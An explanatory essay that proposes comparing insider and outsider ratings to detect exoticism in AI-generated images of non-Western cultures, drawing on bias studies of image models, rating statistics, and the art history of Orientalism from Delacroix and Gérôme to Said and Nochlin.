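# Insider and Outsider Ratings of AI-Generated Depictions of Non-Western Cultures as a Test for Exoticism

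## What the test is and the terms it needs

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. When the prompt names a non-Western country, the people in the picture often wear traditional costume whatever they are doing. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, drew Mexicans in sombreros when they were cooking, at home, at work, hiking and playing soccer, while British cooks wore aprons and chef's hats. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) also reports that models tended to show people doing common activities in traditional or impractical clothes, and that this varied with world region and national income.

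Researchers use "exoticism" to mean depicting a culture in a way that exaggerates what looks distinctive to outsiders, often in place of accurate or ordinary detail. One proposed way to detect it is to compare how members of the depicted culture and people from elsewhere rate the same pictures.

### Five complaints about one picture

A Mexican who dislikes the picture of the cook in the sombrero could have any of several objections, and people who write about such images often treat them as one. One can distinguish the objections by altering the picture a little at a time.

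Suppose the hat is gone and the pot holds plain tomato soup, although the prompt asked for mole, a thick sauce of chillies and spices. The picture is now only inaccurate. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with South Asian participants, describes a real example. When prompted for Heer Ranjha, the lovers of a Punjabi legend, OpenAI's image model DALL-E produced something closer to a monarch or warrior than to a couple from rural Punjab.

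A stereotype is a widely known generalisation about a group, and it may be flattering, insulting, true of some members or false. A picture of a Mexican cook making tacos is stereotyped, because foreigners associate tacos with Mexico, but it is neither wrong nor insulting, since plenty of Mexicans make them at home. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, had small groups from eight countries judge pictures of their own country made with Google's Gemini. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning. Their explanation was that the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

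A picture can also be demeaning without stereotypical details such as a hat or tacos. It might show an ordinary breakfast in an ordinary kitchen but make the cook look stupid. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant marked several portraits as demeaning, because the faces had "double eyelids", which she saw as feeding a harmful Korean preoccupation with looks. In practice, demeaning pictures are often stereotyped and inaccurate too. The Ugandan group, for example, called 60% of its pictures demeaning, apparently in part because they showed only rural and poor settings, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

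A picture of a cook serving pupusas, the stuffed flatbread of El Salvador, as a Mexican speciality confuses two nearby cultures. In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) named this "cultural misappropriation": details of one culture or subculture placed outside their proper context. It is a kind of inaccuracy, but worth separating from other kinds because every detail is true of somewhere nearby and only a person who knows both places will object. One of Kiden and colleagues' Swiss pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only German-speaking Swiss in the group gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence, while the two French-speaking Swiss gave it 4 and 5.

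Sombreros are Mexican, some Mexicans wear them, and the hat is hardly an insult. The problem arises when a depiction shows too many of them or shows them on the wrong occasions. Five of the eight groups in Kiden and colleagues' study made this kind of complaint about clothing. They said the garments did come from their culture but were excessive, overly patterned and out of step with what people of that age or region now wear. The Pakistani group thought the shalwar kameez, the national dress, had been turned into a theatrical costume.

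Exoticism usually draws on a stereotype, but it can occur without one. When Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues asked for images of people from Northeast India giving a lecture, keeping a shop or attending a conference, the results repeatedly showed them dressed in red. The researchers, who all grew up in India, could not say why. They guessed that the red came from traditional tribal dress, but said they lacked the background to be sure. The evidence is only a handful of pictures, but it shows what an exotic image that isn't based on a familiar cliché might look like.

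Another difficulty is that a single picture may contain nothing to object to. A picture of one Mexican in a sombrero is plausible, and the problem appears only when every picture of a Mexican includes the hat. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues distinguish exoticism from plain stereotyping by this persistence, meaning that the costume stays whatever the prompt adds. In the focus groups that Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held in late 2023, a request for Indian women in suits returned only women in sarees. A rater who judges pictures one at a time cannot see this pattern.

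Questionnaires do not always separate exoticism from other complaints. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of how well images meet cultural expectations, asked raters whether a picture showed a stereotype, defined as "a narrow, over-generalized belief, or inaccurate view" of their culture. A yes could therefore mean that the picture over-generalized or that it was inaccurate. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how image models handle less familiar cultural objects, gave raters examples of stereotypes that included modern African cities drawn as slums and ordinary Chinese people drawn as exotic or overly sexual. A high rate of "stereotype" answers on either questionnaire is weak evidence of exoticism in particular.

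### The proposed test

Art historians have long described exoticism as a fantasy that comes more from its consumers than from the culture it is supposed to show. If generated images work the same way, outsiders should accept them as typical more readily than insiders do, because the images would fit the outsiders' fantasy but look wrong to insiders. The rating gap (outsiders' average rating minus insiders' average for the same images) should therefore be above zero.

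Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) provide a basis for the idea in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They collected judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, and found that people inside a region tended to pick out realistic qualities as representative of it, while people outside tended to pick out exaggerated identifiers. They recommended contrasting the two to expose regional stereotyping. Using the contrast to detect exoticism is a further step, and it needs care because ignorance can produce the same gap as fantasy. A rater who does not know that the lederhosen are Bavarian will accept them as Swiss without fantasizing about Switzerland.

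### How outsiders' material gets into a model

Developers train an image model on large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. In the most common design, called diffusion, the training program adds random noise to each picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then gradually turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption. Its pictures of "Mexico" therefore depend heavily on the pictures that people have captioned with that word. A visitor or a travel agency has more reason to label a photograph of a kitchen "Mexican" than the family who lives there. One participant in the Indian focus groups suspected that the training images came "through the lens of mostly a white person visiting India".

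That was a guess, and there is little direct evidence about who took the pictures. More is known about which places they show. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three large training collections and worked out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the samples, African countries 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. These shares depend heavily on the language of the captions. Among Spanish captions in one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%. The figures don't show who took the pictures, since a caption that mentions Kenya could come from a Kenyan, but the paper cites earlier work which found that web images of African countries often reflect Western perspectives and not local ones.

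A language model learns from text by predicting the next word of a passage, comparing its prediction with the actual word, and adjusting its internal settings to do better, over an enormous number of passages. Here too, outsiders may have written much of the text. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content*, which draws on a 2014 report, says that only 16% of its content about Sub-Saharan Africa came from the region. Five countries with unusually active editors raised even that figure. The number is old, but the imbalance seems to have lasted. *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, a SciDev.Net news article, reports that Africans make up 2% of Wikipedia's editors.

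In many commercial systems, a language model now rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and users usually cannot switch this off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined this rewriting in three systems from OpenAI and Google, using everyday prompts such as "a living room". The words that most distinguished the Mexican rewrites included "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos". Urman and colleagues call such a narrow vocabulary flattening, and count it as stereotyping only when the words are also recognisable clichés.

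To find out whether rewriting the prompts changed the pictures, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts as well, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The experiment did not include Mexico, but a sombrero could plausibly come from either the rewriting or the image model.

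### Insiders, outsiders and people in between

An insider is a rater who belongs to the depicted culture, and an outsider is one who does not. A diaspora rater identifies with the depicted culture but lives elsewhere. To recruit raters, researchers have to turn "belongs" into a rule, and they have chosen very different rules.

Hall and colleagues defined insiders by location alone, using regions the size of a continent. Under that rule a rater in Kenya is an insider for a photograph from Nigeria, and a Nigerian who has moved to London is not. The Indian focus groups accepted people who identified as Indian because they had grown up in India or had not lived abroad for more than ten years, which includes much of the diaspora. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), from a team that includes Microsoft Research, used one rater for each of three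 disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each rater was a designated community lead who first built agreement among members about how they wished to appear, and then rated the generated images alone. This gives the ratings a kind of authority that a handful of recruits lacks, but it also hides any disagreement among the members.

Whether diaspora raters count as insiders or outsiders can change a result, and not always in the same direction. In Kiden and colleagues' study, Irish participants living abroad reacted more negatively than residents of Ireland to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness, which reminded them of slights they had experienced abroad. In the Nigerian group, the one participant still living in Nigeria found a picture demeaning, while the other two did not. She was also the only woman in the group, so her reaction may reflect gender rather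 than residence, and the group is too small to tell.

### Ratings, agreement and similarity

Most of the evidence consists of ratings on short scales, and what a number means depends on how the ends of the scale are worded. The community leads rated how well an image matched the way their community wants to appear, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve student volunteers from the research group rated images from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical).

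The proposed test needs a representativeness rating, a judgement of how closely an image resembles what one finds in a given place or culture. *CuRe* asked how likely an image was to represent an object "as it would typically appear in your country or culture". An outsider would answer that question about the wrong country, so a comparison has to name the place. The image of the cook with the tacos could score high on both representativeness and stereotype, so one rating is not simply the inverse of the other.

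Averages hide disagreement. Three raters who give an image 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as three who give it 1, 3 and 5. For this reason researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and anything below 0 is worse than chance. For example, two raters judge whether each of four images is stereotyped. One answers yes, yes, no, no and the other yes, yes, no, yes, so they disagree on one image in four, or 0.25. The eight answers include five yeses and three noes, and two of them drawn at random would differ with a probability of about 0.536. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.536, or about 0.53. If the second rater had answered no, no, yes, yes, contradicting the first every time, alpha would be −0.75.

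Alpha can be low even when nearly all the answers are the same. If one rater says yes to all four images and the other says yes to three, they agree on three of the four. But seven of their eight answers are yes, so chance alone would produce that much agreement, and alpha is 0. For scales with more than two steps, one version of alpha treats 1 against 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 against 5. Kiden and colleagues used that version, and their groups' averages ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria. The Swiss group scored −0.26 on coherence, which the researchers attributed to the German-speaking member's consistently lower marks for pictures of southern German culture. In that case the poor agreement was informative because it showed which insiders could spot the error.

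Embedding similarity compares images or phrases without raters. A model such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, turns each image or phrase into a list of hundreds of numbers, called its embedding. The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the two-entry lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

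Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues illustrate the scale with two pairs of images. A pair that differed in both clothing and background scored 0.37, and a pair that differed only in background scored 0.91. Some researchers instead report the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a similarity of 0.91 becomes a distance of 0.09. Urman and colleagues use distance to measure how much a rewritten prompt for a named country differs from the rewritten prompt with no country in it. Because CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, researchers can also calculate the similarity between an image and a word such as "Africa". Hall and colleagues compared these scores with their raters' judgements.

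## Exoticism in art history as the consumer's fantasy

People who live where pineapples grow do not think of them as exotic. Staszak (2008), in *Qu'est-ce que l'exotisme ?*, argues from such cases that "exotic" works like "here" or "now", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. He says one should ask for whom something is exotic before asking what is exotic. Many art historians take the same approach to pictures, explaining the look of an exotic image mainly by what its buyers and viewers wanted, and less by the place it is supposed to show.

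According to the geographer Staszak, viewers want strangeness, but a mild and pleasant kind. Human sacrifice has long fascinated Europeans, but they have not called it exotic. Viewers also like to feel slightly superior. A wooden house among Japanese rice fields, with a family in kimonos, strikes them as exotic, while a vast modern Japanese city does not, however unfamiliar it is. Above all, they want to recognise what they see. A traveller enjoys a view because it matches pictures already seen at home, so an exotic image has to resemble earlier ones. If Staszak is right, repetition is part of what makes an image exotic, and a painter who avoided it would disappoint the public.

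On this account, an object becomes exotic when someone moves it from a setting where it was ordinary to one where it looks odd. Explaining what the object was for, as a good museum label does, tends to undo this effect.

### Chinoiserie and turquerie

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European merchants brought home Chinese porcelain, lacquer and silk, and European workshops began making goods in a similar style, known as chinoiserie. Staszak notes that the workshops copied the imports with varying care, and some borrowed only motifs or colours. The best-known example is the willow pattern, a blue landscape with a bridge and two birds. Staffordshire potteries printed it on plates from the late eighteenth century, and English writers later added a "Chinese legend" about eloping lovers.

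The architect William Chambers, who had visited Canton in the 1740s with the Swedish East India Company, complained in *Designs of Chinese Buildings* (1757) that most of what the English called Chinese was invention, and that the rest came from poor pictures on porcelain and wallpaper. Yet the pagoda he built at Kew, near London, has ten storeys, and few of the people who came to admire it could have known that Chinese pagodas usually have an odd number.

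Turquerie was the equivalent fashion for Ottoman things. It flourished in the eighteenth century, after the Ottoman army had failed to take Vienna in 1683 and Western Europeans had less reason to fear it. That timing fits the idea that people enjoy strangeness only when it doesn't threaten them, though Ottoman embassies to Paris also encouraged the fashion. In the 1750s Carle Van Loo painted a sultana taking coffee for a Turkish-style bedroom belonging to Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV, and gave the sultana Pompadour's features. The Swiss painter Jean-Étienne Liotard had lived in Constantinople for four years and knew Ottoman clothes well, but he too dressed European sitters in them. The costumes in these portraits could be accurate, but the portraits were still a European fantasy.

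The exotic images in the two fashions are easy to explain as their consumers' fantasies, because Europeans designed, sold and bought the goods, and hardly anyone bought a teapot to learn about China. The work of a painter who travelled, sketched what he saw and exhibited the result as a scene from life is harder to explain this way.

### Women of Algiers

Eugène Delacroix went to North Africa in January 1832 with a French diplomatic mission to the Sultan of Morocco. In six months he filled seven large sketchbooks. He had trouble drawing Muslim women, who alerted their husbands when he tried to sketch them hanging out washing on their roof terraces. Jewish families were more welcoming, and he recorded their clothes, rooms and festivities at length. On the way home he spent three days in Algiers, which French troops had captured in 1830. A merchant there let Delacroix into the women's quarters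 of his house, and Delacroix left with two small sketches.

Delacroix used these sketches to paint *Women of Algiers in Their Apartment*, a canvas more than two metres wide, in Paris in 1834. Three women in loose blouses and gold jewellery sit on the floor of a richly decorated room, and an enslaved Black servant is leaving. Much of the scene comes from observation, and the clothes and furnishings follow the sketches closely. Historians have praised Delacroix for keeping the women dressed and for leaving the words "harem" and "odalisque" (a woman of the harem) out of the title. By contrast, the *Grande Odalisque* of 1814, by his older contemporary Ingres, is a nude, and Ingres painted it without having been to the East.

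The arrangement is more European. The languid poses, open necklines, water pipe and charcoal burner were already standard in European ideas of the harem, which came largely from the *Arabian Nights*. French viewers associated the pipe with hashish or opium and the loose clothing with loose morals. The merchant's house may well have had a pipe, since Algerians smoked them, so an Algerian visitor to the exhibition might not have found any object in the picture false. But the visitor would have noticed that the rest of the household's life was absent. The women do not cook, sew, look after children or talk to each other, and nothing in the room suggests that a foreign army had taken the city four years before.

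Delacroix painted the scene again between 1847 and 1849. He had not been back to Algeria, so the changes did not come from new observation. In the later version a neckline is lower, and the woman on the left, whose stare in 1834 was rather hostile, looks out softly and invitingly. The servant, who was leaving in the first version, now lifts a curtain to show the women to the viewer. The later picture is closer to what a European man might have wished to see. Two paintings prove little, though, and Delacroix may have had purely pictorial reasons for some of the changes, such as the smaller figures and the warmer browns.

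However, some consumers seem to have wanted something different. In 1834, the critic Gustave Planche praised the first version as painting and nothing more. Cézanne later compared its colours to a glass of wine. Art historians usually infer what the public wanted from the pictures it bought, but remarks like these show that people may buy an exotic picture for its colours.

### Segalen and Todorov on admiring what one does not know

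The French naval doctor and writer Victor Segalen wanted to rescue exoticism from this kind of picture. He worked on the subject from 1904 to 1918 but left only notes, published in English as *Essay on Exoticism* (2002). In the opening notes, also published in Spanish as *Del exotismo como una estetica de lo distinto*, he first rejects the palm tree, the camel, the pith helmet and the travel agency. He keeps the sensation of difference, which he defines as the ability to conceive of something other than oneself. A foreign people can produce it, but so can the past, the other sex or nature. He holds that only someone with a strong sense of self can feel it, and that it does not lead to understanding. He calls it the perception of an "eternal incomprehensibility", and tells the reader to be glad that other people's customs will never be fully open to him.

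By that standard, the Mexican cook in the sombrero is not exotic, because nobody is puzzled by him. Segalen's meaning is nearly the opposite of the one used by researchers who study generated images, and of Staszak's, for whom the pleasure lies in recognition. Segalen agrees with them that exoticism happens in the viewer, but he takes this so far that the picture hardly matters, which leaves a rater with nothing to look for. The foreword to the English edition also questions how far he escaped the older exoticism, which presented colonised places as fixed landscapes outside modern time. It compares the poet's position to that of a buyer in front of a commodity.

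Tzvetan Todorov, a Bulgarian-French critic and historian of ideas, was less hopeful. His book *On Human Diversity*, published in French in 1989, examines French thinking about other peoples. Strenski explains in a review, *The Ethics of Ethnocentrism*, that the book especially examines ideas used to justify colonial conquest. Exoticism interests Todorov because it looks like the opposite of contempt. An exoticist, unlike a nationalist, believes that some other people are better than his own. Todorov traces this attitude back to Homer, who called a remote tribe the most just of men.

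The exoticist forms this opinion by starting from what he dislikes at home, such as kings, private property or shame about the body, and imagining a distant people without them. His praise is really a criticism of his own society and has little to do with the people he praises. If he learned more about them, he would probably find that they too have chiefs, property and shame, and he would admire them less. Todorov therefore calls exoticism "praise without knowledge" and considers it a paradox, because praise based on ignorance is hardly praise. Staszak accepts this point but thinks the criticism of home seldom goes deep. He describes it as weariness, felt by people who don't intend to give up the advantages of living where they do.

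Admiration and knowledge may not exclude each other as neatly as Todorov argues. Salmagundi's *Exoticism Redeemed* describes the travel writer Patrick Leigh Fermor landing in Guadeloupe and finding an "atmosphere of entire strangeness" in the robes, the heat and the half-French speech. The strangeness made him curious. He went to the market before reaching his hotel, and within two days he was investigating the Creole language, population and dress. Two days' learning is not much, but the example shows that exotic pleasure can be the start of an acquaintance. Todorov's argument applies better to admirers who stop at the pleasure, as people can when they look at a picture on a wall.

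### Said and Nochlin on power and realistic detail

Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, moved the discussion from taste to power. *Orientalism* (1978) examines how British, French and later American scholars, novelists and officials wrote about the Middle East. Said argues that together they produced "the Orient" as an object that the West could describe, judge and govern. According to the summary of his case in Smarthistory's *The origins of Orientalism*, the distinction between East and West allowed the West to control and authorise views of the East.

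The process Said describes can happen without anyone lying. One traveller publishes an account of Egypt. The next reads it before leaving, sees what it led him to expect, and cites it in his own book. After a few rounds, readers take the agreement among the books for knowledge. Local people seldom get to contribute. Said's example is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian dancer and courtesan whom Gustave Flaubert met on his travels. Flaubert's writing about her helped form a lasting European image of the Oriental woman, but she left no account of herself or of him. He was foreign, male and comparatively rich, which allowed him to speak for her.

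Said examines the style and setting of these representations and their consistency with one another. He says explicitly that his analysis does not depend on whether they were correct or had "fidelity to some great original". Critics have found this inconsistent, because he also calls Orientalism a misrepresentation, which seems to require something real that it misrepresents. The difficulty matters for any test that relies on insiders, because a rater from Cairo can compare a picture with Cairo but is less well placed to judge whether it agrees with two centuries of French books.

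The cover of Said's *Orientalism* showed *The Snake Charmer*, a painting from about 1879 by the French artist Jean-Léon Gérôme. A naked boy, seen from behind, holds up a python in front of a row of men seated against a wall of bright blue tiles. Said never discusses the picture, as the Financial Times (2026) points out in an article about a Gérôme exhibition. The art historian Linda Nochlin did so in her 1983 essay "The Imaginary Orient", and her reading has been associated with the painting ever since.

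Nochlin concentrates on what is missing from the painting. The scene has no history and could be taking place in almost any century. It shows no Europeans, although the picture exists for them to look at. It also shows no sign of the artist, because Gérôme smoothed away his brushwork until the surface looked like a record of fact. This last absence makes the others convincing. A viewer who sees that the tiles are exact, down to the chips and cracks, has no reason to think anyone would invent a cracked tile, and so also accepts the boy, the idle men and the timelessness as accurate. Nochlin adds that dilapidated buildings were themselves a convention of such paintings, one that hinted at the decay of Muslim society.

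The wall resembles tilework in the Topkapi Palace in Istanbul, while European travellers associated snake charmers with Egypt, where Gérôme had spent eight months in 1856. He combined real things that did not belong together, much as Gemini did when it depicted the Swiss in lederhosen. Smarthistory's *Jean-Léon Gérôme, The Snake Charmer* calls the result "a fantasy masquerading as ethnography" and notes that Gérôme sold such scenes to European and American buyers. *Reconsidering Gérôme* (2021), a thesis on the painting's history in the United States, discusses its place in Alfred Corning Clark's collection and connects the display of Clark's Gérômes with competing ideas of masculinity. The United States had no colonies in the Middle East, so an American collector would not have wanted the picture simply to confirm his country's rule there.

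A reply to Nochlin in the Swedish magazine Axess disputes her reading of the faces. It argues that the seated men do not look uncomfortable and that the alienation she finds in the scene is her own. It also objects that the painting is set in Turkey, where there was no French colonial presence for Gérôme to leave out. The point about colonial rule is fair, but Istanbul in 1879 had many European residents and an underground railway, and if the snake charmer is Egyptian, French and British officials were already supervising his government's finances. The disagreement about the faces is harder to resolve because each side relies on its own response to the painting, and Nochlin's was not constant. At a panel at the Getty 27 years after the essay, she recalled that the paintings had once put her off "to the depths of my being" and admitted that they had also seduced her.

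### The replies of MacKenzie and Irwin

John MacKenzie, a British historian of empire, thinks Said's followers have made the arts look far more uniform than they were. His *Orientalism: History, Theory and the Arts* (1995) covers painting, architecture, design, music and theatre. He argues that many Western artists turned to the East out of admiration, found forms there that their own traditions lacked, and used them to criticise industrial Europe. The designer Owen Jones fits this description. He spent months in the 1830s measuring the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, to learn how its patterns worked rather than to use them as a backdrop for exotic figures. In *The Grammar of Ornament* (1856), he recommended Islamic principles of pattern and colour to British manufacturers.

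In *For Lust of Knowing* (2006), Robert Irwin, a historian of the medieval Middle East, defends the scholars and calls Said's *Orientalism* a work of "malignant charlatanry". He describes the scholars as obsessive, often unworldly people who cared about grammar and manuscripts, and says some opposed their own governments' policies in the region. Germany led the field for much of the nineteenth century without ruling any Arab country, and Said largely left the Germans out.

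Irwin's evidence weakens Said's history of scholarship more than it weakens the idea that pictures catered to buyers, since a professor in Leipzig could edit Arabic texts faultlessly while the family next door hung a harem scene in the dining room. MacKenzie's objection bears on pictures more directly. But admiration alone cannot distinguish Jones from the buyers of harem scenes or Todorov's exoticists, who also admired the East. The difference is whether the admirer wanted to learn anything that might correct him, which the finished object may not reveal.

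Defenders of Orientalist painting can also say that every picture leaves things out, and that nobody objects when a Dutch still life omits the Dutch navy. This is a good argument against treating an omission in a single painting as proof of anything. It is weaker against a whole genre that always omits the same things, and weaker still when the same public accepts a different rule for pictures of itself. French buyers in the 1870s could choose among paintings of French railway stations, cafés and boulevards as well as peasants in costume, while the paintings of the Middle East available to them mostly showed costume.

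### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Some scholars make falsity part of the definition of exoticism. Kapferer and Theodossopoulos (2016), in *Against Exoticism*, a collection of essays by anthropologists, define it as "the construction of false and unsubstantiated difference". Applied to single pictures, this definition would miss too many exotic ones. Staszak describes tourist buses in Kenya that stop at the gate of a game reserve, where "Maasai warriors" dance for a fee, and hotels in Tahiti that spread white sand beside the pool because the island's black beaches disappoint guests. A photograph of the dance or the pool would be accurate but still exotic, because somebody arranged the scene to match pictures the visitors already knew.

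A mistake doesn't make a picture exotic either. A misspelt sign on a painting of a Cairo pharmacy is an error, but it serves nobody's fantasy. An insider would mark both pictures down if she disliked them, or just the pharmacy if she cared only about facts. Her scores wouldn't identify the exotic picture in either case.

The definition works better for a set of pictures. Suppose that one man in twenty in a Mexican town wears a sombrero. A hundred portraits with five sombreros represent the town fairly. A hundred with ninety-five do not, although each could be a faithful likeness of someone who lives there. The false difference lies in the proportions, so raters would need to see many outputs together, preferably beside outputs for the outsiders' own country. Next to British cooks in aprons, which at least have to do with cooking, it is easier to notice that the Mexicans' sombreros have to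 do only with being Mexican. (One can also count such repetitions by computer, without asking anybody.)

Even with a well-chosen set, insiders know whether the pictures resemble their lives but may not know what a viewer in Paris or Ohio gets from them. Some members of depicted cultures have also painted, collected and enjoyed exotic images. If exoticism is a relation between an image and its consumer, at least half of the evidence has to come from the consumer, so outsiders in a rating study are more than a control group for the insiders.

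It is less clear which outsiders to ask. Staszak thinks that exoticism in the full sense has so far been Western, because only the West has imposed its own position as the centre from which everyone measures distance, though he allows that Turkish, Russian or Japanese versions may have existed. Gauthier (2008), in *L'Occident peut-il être exotique?*, surveys several proposals for an exoticism that runs in other directions. One is the literary scholar Koffi Anyinefa's "exotisme de renvoi", which, as *L'exotisme et ses versions* explains, covers what people from former colonies say about the former colonial powers. If Staszak is right, Nigerian raters of pictures of Mexico may be ignorant of Mexico without sharing the European fantasy about it, and averaging their scores with those of French raters would hide that difference. If the fantasy has spread along with Western films and advertising,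 the two groups should answer alike. Researchers can check this by reporting each group of outsiders separately.

The question put to outsiders also matters, because a representativeness rating records what they believe about a place, and people can hold a mistaken belief without wishing it were true. Todorov's exoticist is ignorant, but he also likes what he imagines and has some reason not to give it up. To test for this attachment, a researcher could ask outsiders which of several pictures they would choose for a wall or a travel brochure, tell them what people in the place normally wear, and then ask again. Raters who were merely misinformed should change their view of what is typical and have no special attachment to the costume, while raters with a fantasy might accept the correction and still pick the sombrero. Even that choice would need interpreting, since some raters, like Planche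 in 1834, may just prefer the colours.

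## How members of depicted cultures judged such images before AI

Using insiders to detect exoticism assumes that they dislike exotic images of their own culture, or at least notice what is odd about them. Some do, and The Washington Times (2012) quoted Said as saying that Orientalist art and literature had "very little to do with what I know about my own background". But other members of depicted cultures have painted such images, paid millions for them or defended them against protesters.

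### An Ottoman painter in the Orientalist style

Osman Hamdi Bey (1842–1910) was an insider by almost any rule. He came from Constantinople, directed the Ottoman Empire's main museum and pioneered Ottoman archaeology. He had studied painting in Paris in the 1860s and worked in the smooth, detailed manner of Gérôme. His best-known picture, *The Tortoise Trainer* (1906), shows an old man in a turban and a long red robe trying to train tortoises. Few educated men in Constantinople dressed like that in 1906, because the fez and Western-style clothes had come in generations earlier. Someone who objects to the Mexican cook's sombrero could object to the robe for the same reason.

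Most interpreters take Osman Hamdi's *The Tortoise Trainer* as a satire on the slow reform of the Ottoman Empire, with the painter perhaps as the trainer. On that reading, the trainer's outdated costume is part of the satire. An Ottoman official might have understood this at once, while a foreign visitor to an exhibition saw only a picturesque Turk.

Historians disagree about Osman Hamdi's work. Zeynep Çelik reads it as a reply to European Orientalism, since his figures study, argue and make music, whereas French painters tended to show Orientals lounging. Edhem Eldem thinks that Osman Hamdi looked at the old Orient much as a Parisian would and painted largely for foreign exhibitions. *Mihrab* (1901), which hung at the Royal Academy in London in 1903, is hard to fit into either account. It shows a woman in a low-cut yellow dress sitting on a Quran stand, with religious books strewn on the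 floor at her feet. A pious Ottoman would probably have rated it far lower than a Londoner did, but the reason would have been its irreverence, which has little to do with exoticism.

### Middle Eastern collectors of Orientalist paintings

According to the business news site AGBI, Osman Hamdi's *Young Woman Reading* sold for £5.7 million in 2019, against a low estimate of £600,000, and Arab collectors lead the demand for Orientalist art. They also buy works by European Orientalists. The art historian Volait (2014) traces this taste to the nineteenth century in *Middle Eastern collections of Orientalist painting*. In 1876 a Paris dealer supplied the sultan's palace in Constantinople with French paintings, some of Oriental subjects, reportedly on Gérôme's advice.

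Volait's evidence suggests that Arab interest in Orientalist pictures revived earlier than the 1990s, when The Washington Times said it began. The Mathaf gallery opened in London in 1975 to sell contemporary Arab art, but its Middle Eastern customers wanted Orientalist pictures. Arab collections reportedly supplied 40% of the loans to a major London exhibition of such pictures in 1978, the year Said published *Orientalism*.

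Collectors most often say they value the paintings as records. The Egyptian businessman Shafik Gabr, who owned about a hundred by 2010, divides Orientalists into those who carefully painted what they saw and those who invented scenes in the studio, and he is really interested only in the careful ones. He calls them "respectful onlookers" and says Egyptians owe them a debt. One of his favourites is *The Palace Guard* by the Austrian painter Ludwig Deutsch, which he bought for $1.6 million. It shows a Nubian soldier with a spear in front of a carved door, and Gabr sees pride in the man's gaze. A co-curator of a British Museum exhibition told The National's *Impressions of Arabia* that many collectors from the region regard the works as important visual records of their heritage.

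If asked, Gabr would presumably have given *The Palace Guard* a high mark for representativeness, and the rating gap would have been small or even negative. His mark would be weak evidence that the picture is accurate, because nobody alive has seen a palace guard in the Cairo of 1900, and a modern Egyptian depends on books and old pictures just as a foreigner does. The catalogue of the Najd collection, which belongs to an anonymous Saudi businessman, describes another Deutsch painting, *The Chess Players*, as probably a mixture of experience and "clever reconstruction" from objects and photographs. The dealer who assembled the collection wrote that its owner wanted the "true customs and traditions of the Arab peoples". But the collection also includes Gérôme's picture of a dancer whose breasts show through transparent muslin, which suggests that the owner or his dealer also chose pictures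 for other reasons.

Buying an Orientalist picture doesn't always mean approving of it. An adviser to the Emir of Qatar described the country's collection, which had about 900 works by 2010, as a way of "de-Orientalizing" exotic scenes by presenting them again under local control. Qatar Museums tells visitors in *About the galleries* that Orientalism often consists of misinterpretations. Volait also points out that the collectors are a few handfuls of people from a very small segment of their societies. Egyptians who couldn't afford a painting by Deutsch may judge his work differently.

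### Kimono Wednesdays

In 2015 the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston invited visitors to try on a kimono in front of *La Japonaise*, Claude Monet's 1876 portrait of his wife Camille in a blonde wig and a red Japanese robe. The event, called "Kimono Wednesdays", was due to run on Wednesday evenings from 24 June to 29 July. The kimono was a replica of the painted robe, made in Kyoto for Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, to accompany the painting's tour of Japan. Visitors there had also tried it on, apparently without complaint.

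A small group of mostly Asian American protesters soon appeared beside the painting with signs calling the event racist and Orientalist. According to MPR News' *Confederate flag down. Now about that kimono* (2015), one of them, Christina Wang, told reporters that American media either ignored Asians or showed them as "exoticized, mystical, dragon ladies, prostitutes", and that the event was part of that legacy. The museum apologised in early July, as WBUR's *Boston's MFA Cancels 'Kimono Wednesdays' After Protests* (2015) reported, and then let visitors touch the robe but not wear it.

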